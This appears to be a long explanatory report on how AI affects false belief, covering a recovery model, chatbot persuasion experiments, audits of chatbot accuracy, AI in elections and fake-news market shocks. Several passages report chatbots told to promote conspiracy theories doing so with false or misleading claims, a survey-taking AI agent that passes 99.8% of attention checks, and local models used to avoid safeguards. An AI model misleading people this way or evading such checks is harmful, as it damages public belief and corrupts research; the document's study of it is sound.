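The argument does not show that truth wins by itself. Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and the bixonimania case suggests that neglect can protect an error about as well as censorship can. Refutation is also messier than Popper's logic implies. When large studies found no link between MMR and autism, some of Wakefield's defenders replied that the vaccine harmed only a small group of susceptible children, too few for such studies to detect. Popper objected to such rescues because they make a theory harder to test, but people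 can still believe them.

The number of errors still matters. Critics have limited time, and a hundred researchers will not write an open letter about every paper. If AI makes false claims much easier to produce but no easier to check, more of them will go unexamined, even in a society with the free debate that Mill defended.

### How fast a population recovers

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Let B be the share of a population who believe some falsehood. Each month, people who don't believe it become believers at a rate i, the rate of misleading, and believers give it up at a rate c, the rate of correction. The share then changes each month by

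i(1 − B) − cB.

B stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at B = i/(i + c). With i = 0.02 and c = 0.18, that is 10%. At that point, 2% of the 90% who don't believe the falsehood take it up each month, and 18% of the 10% who believe it give it up. Both flows are 1.8% of the population.

If the misleading then stops, i is zero and B shrinks at the rate c. B halves in a time of ln 2 / c, or about 0.69 / c.

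| | i | c | Share who believe it | Months to halve once misleading stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.18 | 10% | 4 |
| Misleading doubles | 0.04 | 0.18 | 18% | 4 |
| Correction halves | 0.02 | 0.09 | 18% | 8 |
| Both are a tenth of the starting point | 0.002 | 0.018 | 10% | 39 |

Either doubling the rate at which people are misled (i) or halving the rate at which they are corrected (c) raises false belief to 18%, because the level depends only on the ratio of i to c. A survey could not show which had happened. It also could not distinguish a society at the starting rates from one where both rates are a tenth as high, since 10% of people are wrong in each. But once people stop being misled, false belief halves in four months in the first society and takes more than three years to halve in the second.

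Weak correction also takes longer than propaganda to show up in surveys. Suppose two societies are at the starting point. A propaganda campaign in one raises i tenfold, to 0.2, while the other loses nine-tenths of its capacity for correction, so c falls to 0.018. False belief rises toward 53% in both, but after three months it has reached 39% in the first society and only 15% in the second. The second society will take about ten times as long to recover, even though its problem looks smaller at that point.

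AI could raise or lower either rate. A chatbot that repeats an invented disease raises i, and one that keeps repeating it after journals have withdrawn the evidence lowers c. But Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT now correct anyone who asks them about bixonimania, and few retraction notices reach so many people. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured i or c for any of the cases above.

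The model also assumes that people are misled only by outside sources, although believers often recruit other believers. If the rate of misleading is instead proportional to the share who already believe, say 0.12 × B, that share falls to zero when the correction rate c is 0.18 but settles at 25% when c is 0.09. Halving the rate of correction can therefore make a falsehood persist when it would otherwise have died out.

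Another simplification is that every believer is equally easy to correct. In practice, the believers who are easiest to correct change their minds first, so those who remain are harder to correct. If half of the believers in the starting case would never change their minds, false belief would fall from 10% towards 5% but no lower, however good the evidence against it.

Finally, the model includes beliefs but not what people did while they held them. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the MMR vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and did not return above 90% until around 2011. By then many parents had stopped believing Wakefield, but some of the children who had missed the vaccine were teenagers and still had no protection. When measles broke out around Swansea, in Wales, in late 2012, doctors reported more than a thousand suspected cases,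 many of them in teenagers.

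## Experiments on how far AI changes people's beliefs

Experiments have measured how far one conversation with a chatbot changes a person's mind, but nobody has measured how fast AI misleads or corrects a whole population. In most of these experiments, volunteers rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers assign people at random to this chat or to a comparison group, so a difference between the groups' average ratings should come from the conversation.

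An effect of ten percentage points means that the average rating moved by ten points on this scale, not that one person in ten changed sides. Most of the statements concern policies, and someone who comes to support a policy after hearing good reasons has suffered no content damage. The political experiments therefore mainly measure how powerful the method is. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to measuring false belief.

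### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest political experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. The average chatbot raised agreement with its assigned position by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

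Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable chatbot, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can avoid any safeguards that large companies build into their models.

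Tailoring arguments to the listener added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, and none from conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Their sample was very large, so they could easily detect a gain of three or four points.

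The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

However, the more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. Fact-checking found 81% of all claims accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, whereas the average chatbot made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. A user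 would therefore see between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but also more than three times as many accurate ones.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones and start making false claims.

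### Debaters, canvassers and voters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

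The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters were less persuasive than the AI even though they included four world champions, had chosen the issues, had researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Among listeners who began by opposing the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

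The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The design may have slightly exaggerated the AI's advantage, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

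Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

The last experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

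Voters were harder to move, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election (about 2,300 people) and the 2025 elections in Canada (about 1,500) and Poland (about 2,100). Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the researchers compared people who had talked with opposing chatbots, without a neutral control group.

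| Candidate | Gap between the two groups in the share who would vote for the candidate |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (US) | 3.1 points |
| Donald Trump (US) | 2.2 points |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 points |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 points |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 points |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 points |

Each gap is the difference between two opposing campaigns, so the effect of a single chatbot is smaller. In the United States, it was about 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

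In Canada, a chatbot told to avoid facts and evidence raised the share voting for Poilievre by only 2.5 points, while one that could use them raised it by 7.2. The same restriction made no clear difference for Carney. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the research, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although all the chatbots were told to stick to facts.

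### Into and out of conspiracy theories

The same method can weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds, while a control group chatted about something else. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about a fifth on average.

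This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional needs and so resist evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why the dialogues work by changing one feature at a time. They still worked when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts and evidence. Apparently, many believers had never heard a good answer to their reasons for believing.

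An AI system could use the same approach to spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards then argued for or against it. In this first experiment, with 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. With OpenAI's safeguards in place, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as readily and nearly as effectively.

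Fact-checking rated 91% of these theories false, so the rise of 13.6 points is largely content damage. The experiment had no control group, but in earlier experiments, people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. Participants also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the correcting AI's, and their trust in AI rose more after it misled them than after it corrected them.

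One difference favoured the truth: arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The misleading conversations tended to make people think a theory might have some truth to it, while the correcting ones more often persuaded them to stop believing it.

### How much remains

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | How much of the effect remained |
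|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy beliefs | Two months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, preference between US candidates | Over a month | 26% to 34%, depending on the method |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political issues | Five to ten months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | Four and a half months | None detectable |

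The American figure of 34% is uncertain. Lin and colleagues got it by checking whether the people whose preference had moved most at first were still the furthest from where they started. When they compared the two groups directly, they got 26%, which they could not distinguish from zero. They did detect a gap of about three points in the share who would vote for Harris, but detected none for Trump.

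In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, so AI still led them, but its lead had narrowed to 1.5 points.

It's not clear why corrected conspiracy beliefs stayed corrected while political opinions drifted back. Perhaps people hear both sides of a political question every week but rarely hear a fresh defence of a particular conspiracy theory. Nobody knows how long a conspiracy belief lasts after an AI system has persuaded someone of it, because the researchers corrected the belief the same day for ethical reasons.

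The effects of repeated conversations might also add up. If a monthly chat always added ten points and 40% of the total remained after each month, the effect would level off at about 17 points just after each chat and 7 just before the next. No experiment here tested this, and later conversations may well do less than the first. An effect that fades in a month could still matter if the conversation happens the day before a vote.

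### Outside the survey

All these participants were paid. In the comparison with debaters, they earned about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to spend that long being argued with about housing policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this reluctance may be the main limit on AI persuasion in practice. The effect on a country depends on how many people have such conversations, as well as on the effect of each conversation, which an experiment can estimate.

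In an election or a public controversy, the other side also gets to reply. These experiments came closest to including such a reply when Costello and colleagues corrected everyone their AI had misled. A second chatbot rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, and participants knew that the first chatbot had deceived them.

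Opponents can also make an AI less persuasive by calling it biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among economists. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds. It persuaded them less when they had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, so in this case the warning protected their misconceptions.

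Ratings on a scale also don't show how people will act. Lin and colleagues recorded how people said they would vote, and giving up a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, so a chatbot that changes many opinions may change few votes.

Costello and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points. When the AI argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most nine points, which could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. However, these were mock posts that nobody published.

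### Who sets the instructions

Whether a stream of factual claims from an AI leaves people better or worse informed seems to depend mostly on what the developer or user tells the AI to do. In one experiment with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead.

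The developer's choices can have the same effect without any such instruction. In the experiment with social media posts, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence:

| Model with instructions to promote the theory | Change in belief | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 89% |
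| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. The other three did roughly what the researchers asked, and the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, but this result fits the earlier evidence that chatbots can persuade people without lying.

Checking individual claims is not enough, because a chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing facts that look suspicious and leaving out the context that explains them. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which GPT-4o promoted a theory. It rose by about 11 points in the two experiments without an instruction to be truthful, and by 5 points in the one with it.

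## How much false belief there is, and how it is counted

Estimating how much false belief AI causes in a population requires distinguishing four quantities. *Items in circulation* are the false posts, articles, videos and chatbot answers that exist, whether or not anyone sees them. *Exposure* is how often people see them. *Belief* is the share of people who think a false claim is true, and *caused belief* is the share who think so only because of what they saw.

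Suppose a propagandist publishes 10,000 machine-written articles claiming that an election was rigged. In a country of a million adults, 5,000 people read at least one, and a survey finds that 100,000 adults believe the claim. At most 5,000 of those believers could have got the belief directly from the articles. If 4,000 of the readers already believed the claim, the articles persuaded at most 1,000 of them. The propagandist could publish ten times as many articles without changing any of the other numbers.

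Counts of shared items can also mislead because a few people do most of the sharing. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a study that followed 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter before the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 people, about 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites.

### Facebook and the Covid-19 vaccine

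Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand came close to measuring caused belief in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, published in *Science* in 2024. They worked in three steps:

1. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about Covid-19 vaccines and measured the effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. Headlines with false claims lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health, whether or not it was true.
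2. They used other participants' ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021.
3. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many people had seen the link, and estimated the total effect per user across about 233 million American users.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives both estimates:

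| Type of link | Views | Change in vaccination intentions per user |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation | 8.7 million | −0.05 points |
| Unflagged, but suggesting that the vaccine was harmful | Hundreds of millions | −2.28 points |

The unflagged links did about 46 times as much damage as the flagged ones. Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they got only one view for every 27 users. Dividing the flagged links' total effect by that exposure gives about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points in the experiment.

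A *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). According to the article, the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article, so a reader could easily have concluded that the vaccine had killed him. This is content damage, but a count of false claims would miss it because nothing in the item was false. However, fact-checkers examine only a small part of what people post, so some of the unflagged links were inaccurate.

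The estimate of 2.28 points is uncertain for two reasons. The experiment measured the intentions participants stated in a survey, not how many people skipped the vaccine. Adding up the effects also assumes that a tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. If it has less, the estimate for unflagged links is too high, because users saw far more of those. But even if the true figure were half as large, unflagged links would still have had more than twenty times the effect of flagged ones. The loss of 2.28 points corresponds to about 5.3 million people, and in an exploratory calculation the researchers estimated that up to 3 million vaccinations were lost.

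### Why estimates of exposure differ so much

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020), Allen and colleagues combined data on what Americans watched on television and read on computers and phones. Fake news sites accounted for 0.15% of the average person's daily media consumption. All news accounted for at most 14.2%, most of it on television, so fake news was about 1% of the news people consumed.

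Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives much higher figures. The non-profit and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and asked professional fact-checkers to classify them. *Prevalence* was the number of false or misleading posts divided by the total number of false, credible and unverifiable posts.

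| Platform | Prevalence (95% confidence interval) | AI-generated share of the false or misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 0% |

The figure of a quarter for false posts on TikTok applies only to posts the researchers found by searching for about 100 keywords per language on health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine. Half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The researchers also excluded entertainment, sport and anything else irrelevant to public affairs. The American figure of 0.15% is a share of all media use, and it includes only sites known for fabrication. Both figures could be right, because the American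 one covers everything a person reads or watches in a day, while the TikTok one covers what they see when a disputed topic comes up.

Multiplying the last column by prevalence suggests that about 6% of what people saw on these topics on TikTok was false or misleading and AI-generated. Most of the AI-generated falsehoods on TikTok and YouTube concerned health, and some showed invented doctors. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that only 16.5% of the AI-generated falsehoods carried a visible label. These figures don't show how much AI added to the total, since some of these accounts would have posted similar falsehoods without it. TikTok's overall prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% within the year, but that could have happened whether or not AI added to the total.

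### Wrong answers from AI assistants

AI assistants are now another source of exposure. In a survey by the British media regulator Ofcom, 21% of adults said they had used AI for news in the past month, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In May and June of that year, 22 broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

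The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, so the overall figure does not mean that assistants are wrong almost half the time. Gemini also raised the average a lot, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with 30% to 37% for the others. The average also depended on which questions were asked. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

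The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because they compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users do. Still, the BBC's figures show that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between its first audit and this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the assistants gave those answers.

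*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a more recent test, in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. Their errors were often out-of-date facts. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

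Chatbots do worse on new rumours. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims its staff were about to debunk, and found 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with false claims that it has already identified. Its results for ten leading chatbots, as NewsGuard and The Decoder report them, support two opposite headlines:

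| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots repeated falsehoods about twice as often, and debunked them more often, because they had stopped declining to answer. They also became less accurate, as the share of their answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%.

In August 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested chatbots on false claims that favour China. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to respond. The fall from 35% to 24% is not a trend, because the claims were different. In the same month, NPR reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that chatbots did well on 30 questions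 about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, but it advised more caution with some of the AI summaries above search results.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims in Google's summaries against the pages the summaries cited. About 4% of the claims conflicted with those pages, and the researchers could not find support there for another 7%. A claim can be true even if its source doesn't support it, so these percentages are not error rates. None of these audits measured whether anyone believed a wrong answer.

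### AI content in elections

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that AI fakes had only small effects on the elections of 2024, which many commentators had expected them to disrupt. AI makes false material cheaper to produce, but there was already more of it than people wanted to read. Most voters pay little attention to politics, and those who look for false stories usually agree with them already, so additional fakes change few votes.

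The available counts fit this argument. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the main elections of 2024. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or AI-aided disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

Critics have objected to both the reasoning and the evidence. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024 about misinformation in general, argued that low average exposure can hide serious harm. The false claim that Joe Biden stole the 2020 American election, for instance, helped bring a crowd to the Capitol. Counts of AI fakes also miss any that nobody recognised, and machine-written text is hard to recognise. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that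 2024 is a poor guide to the future because groups of AI agents could soon imitate whole communities and make fringe opinions look popular.

Simon and Altay seem to be right about 2024, but their conclusion may not hold for later years. AI-generated posts made up 7% of the false or misleading Facebook posts in Science Feedback's October 2025 sample. This is well above Meta's figure for the year before, although the two samples cover different countries and topics. The persuasion experiments also found that chatbots could shift voting intentions by several points in Canada and Poland. People who ask an assistant whom to vote for have chosen to hear its answer, unlike people who come across a fake video and can ignore it.

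Evidence from later elections is mostly anecdotal. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes, so the fake did not decide the result, though it may have lost her some votes. Ofcom surveyed 5,550 people about the British local and devolved elections of May 2026 and found that they got their information mainly from broadcasters and the parties.

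### Jokes, guesses and artificial respondents

Researchers usually measure belief by asking people, and some answers do not reflect what people believe. In 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the question to a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, 3% agreed. The first poll used an opt-in panel, which people join for small rewards, and some members click through without reading or give absurd answers. In another opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 told Pew that they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

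Guessing also inflates survey estimates of false belief. If 10% of people believe a false claim, 30% know it is false and the other 60% pick "true" or "false" at random, 40% will answer "true" and be counted as believers.

People also use surveys to show support for their side. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations, without naming the events, and asked which showed more people. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump's voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's. Some had presumably recognised it as Trump's inauguration and chose it to support him. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers more than halved the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Polls therefore count some answers as false beliefs that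 respondents would change if they were paid to be correct.

AI adds a newer problem, which is that the respondent may not be a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers and adapts its writing to that person's education. Survey companies try to catch careless or automated respondents with instructions to follow and logic puzzles. Some also set tasks that a machine can do but most people cannot, so that a correct answer points to a machine. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

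Even a few such respondents could distort estimates of rare beliefs. If 60 of the 1,500 people in a survey endorse a conspiracy theory, the result is 4%. Adding 60 AI agents that also endorse it raises the result to 7.7%. Westwood's agent could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly, so similar agents could inflate the effects measured in persuasion experiments that recruit people online.

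This shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many are already taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstates the case and conflates distinct risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*, an outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, said that a new analysis by a team including Prolific employees was rigorous, and that the broader challenge included organised fraud by people. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in survey accounts, in which an apparent bot is often someone abroad who speaks little English and wants the payment. For now, people like these probably distort surveys more than AI agents do.

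### From one conversation to a country

Allen, Watts and Rand's method also works for a rough estimate of what AI could do to belief in a whole population:

change in average belief = effect per exposure × share exposed × persistence.

Suppose an AI system argues for a conspiracy theory and each conversation raises belief by 13.6 points, as in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues. If 21% of adults use AI for news and a tenth of those have this conversation, 2.1% of adults are exposed. The persistence of such beliefs is unknown, so suppose that 40% of the effect remains after a month, roughly as with political opinions. Average belief after a month would then be higher by

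13.6 × 0.021 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11 points.

If the effect did not fade, the result would be 0.29 points. With ten times as many conversations and the original fading, it would be 1.1 points. A weak message can change the average as much as a strong one if more people see it. For example, a headline that moved people by one point but reached 24% of them, roughly the reach of the *Chicago Tribune* story on Facebook, would change the average by 0.24 points before any fading.

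An ordinary poll could not detect a change of 0.11 points. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by about 30 points, researchers would need to survey roughly a million people before the change and another million afterward to have a good chance of detecting it. They would do better to study the 2.1% who had the conversation, whose belief would still be more than five points higher after a month.

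The three factors are also not independent. The 13.6 points come from participants who were unsure about the theory, whereas people who choose to discuss it with a chatbot may already believe it, which would leave less room for their belief to increase. The share of people exposed is the least certain number here, because the one-tenth figure is an assumption. For the vaccine study, Facebook supplied records of how many people had seen each link. But private conversations with a chatbot are much harder to study than public posts, and when Science Feedback asked six platforms for a random sample of public posts, only LinkedIn supplied one.

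## Fabricated events in a military or financial crisis

Even the largest poll would miss a false belief that a few people hold for an hour. If ten officials wrongly think for an hour that an enemy has attacked, that is ten person-hours of false belief, compared with almost 90 billion if a million people are wrong about a vaccine for ten years. But the officials' *acute* misbelief could lead them to order an air strike within the hour, whereas the *diffuse* misbelief about the vaccine does harm through many separate choices, some of which better evidence could still change.

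The harm from an acute false belief depends largely on timing. Someone has to act on it before the correction arrives, and the act has to be hard to undo. Let D be the time from the false report to the decision, C the correction time, and U the time for which people can still reverse the decision at little cost. Lasting harm follows if

C > D + U.

Suppose the officials send bombers after 20 minutes, and the bombers need 40 minutes to reach their target. A correction after 50 minutes is late but still useful, because the pilots can turn back, while one after 61 minutes can no longer save the target.

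### Markets that moved for a few minutes

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 1% between 1:08 and 1:10, from 14,697 to 14,549, according to Silverstein (2013), in *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*. Reuters estimated that the broader S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion, as KQED (2013) reported.

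The Associated Press (2013) declared the tweet false at 1:12, and the Dow had rebounded by 1:13. The fall had stopped at 1:10, two minutes before that statement, so some traders had probably already begun to doubt the news. Anyone who sold at 1:10 and bought back at 1:13 still lost about 1%, which went to calmer traders.

On 22 May 2023, an image that was probably AI-generated appeared to show smoke from an explosion near the Pentagon. The Russian state outlet RT repeated the claim of an explosion, as did a Twitter account with a blue verification mark that falsely suggested a link to Bloomberg News. West Hawaii Today (2023) reports that the S&P 500 briefly fell 0.3% while gold and government bonds rose. Local authorities denied the explosion within 20 minutes, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the county fire department tweeted just before 10:30 a.m. But the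 index was already back in positive territory at 10:11, according to Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023). Dips of 0.3% are common on ordinary mornings, and Snopes says only that the image may have caused this one.

The plain-text tweet of 2013 moved the market about three times as much as the picture did. Traders had good reason to trust the Associated Press's Twitter account, whereas the picture came from accounts with weaker reputations and showed a building that was not the Pentagon. AI makes such pictures easy to produce, but it doesn't give the accounts that post them a reputation for reliability.

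An official with a reputation can move a market without any AI. On 10 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, wrongly posted that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Fortune (2026) reported that American crude oil fell by as much as 19%, though oil was already falling that day, so the post can't explain the whole drop. The post stayed up for about 25 minutes before it was deleted, according to investingLive (2026), though other reports said about ten. Oil then recovered some of the loss, and the White House confirmed that no escort had taken place.

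### Threats and footage between armed states

On 20 December 2016, the website AWD News published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad* points out that the story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held the post. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

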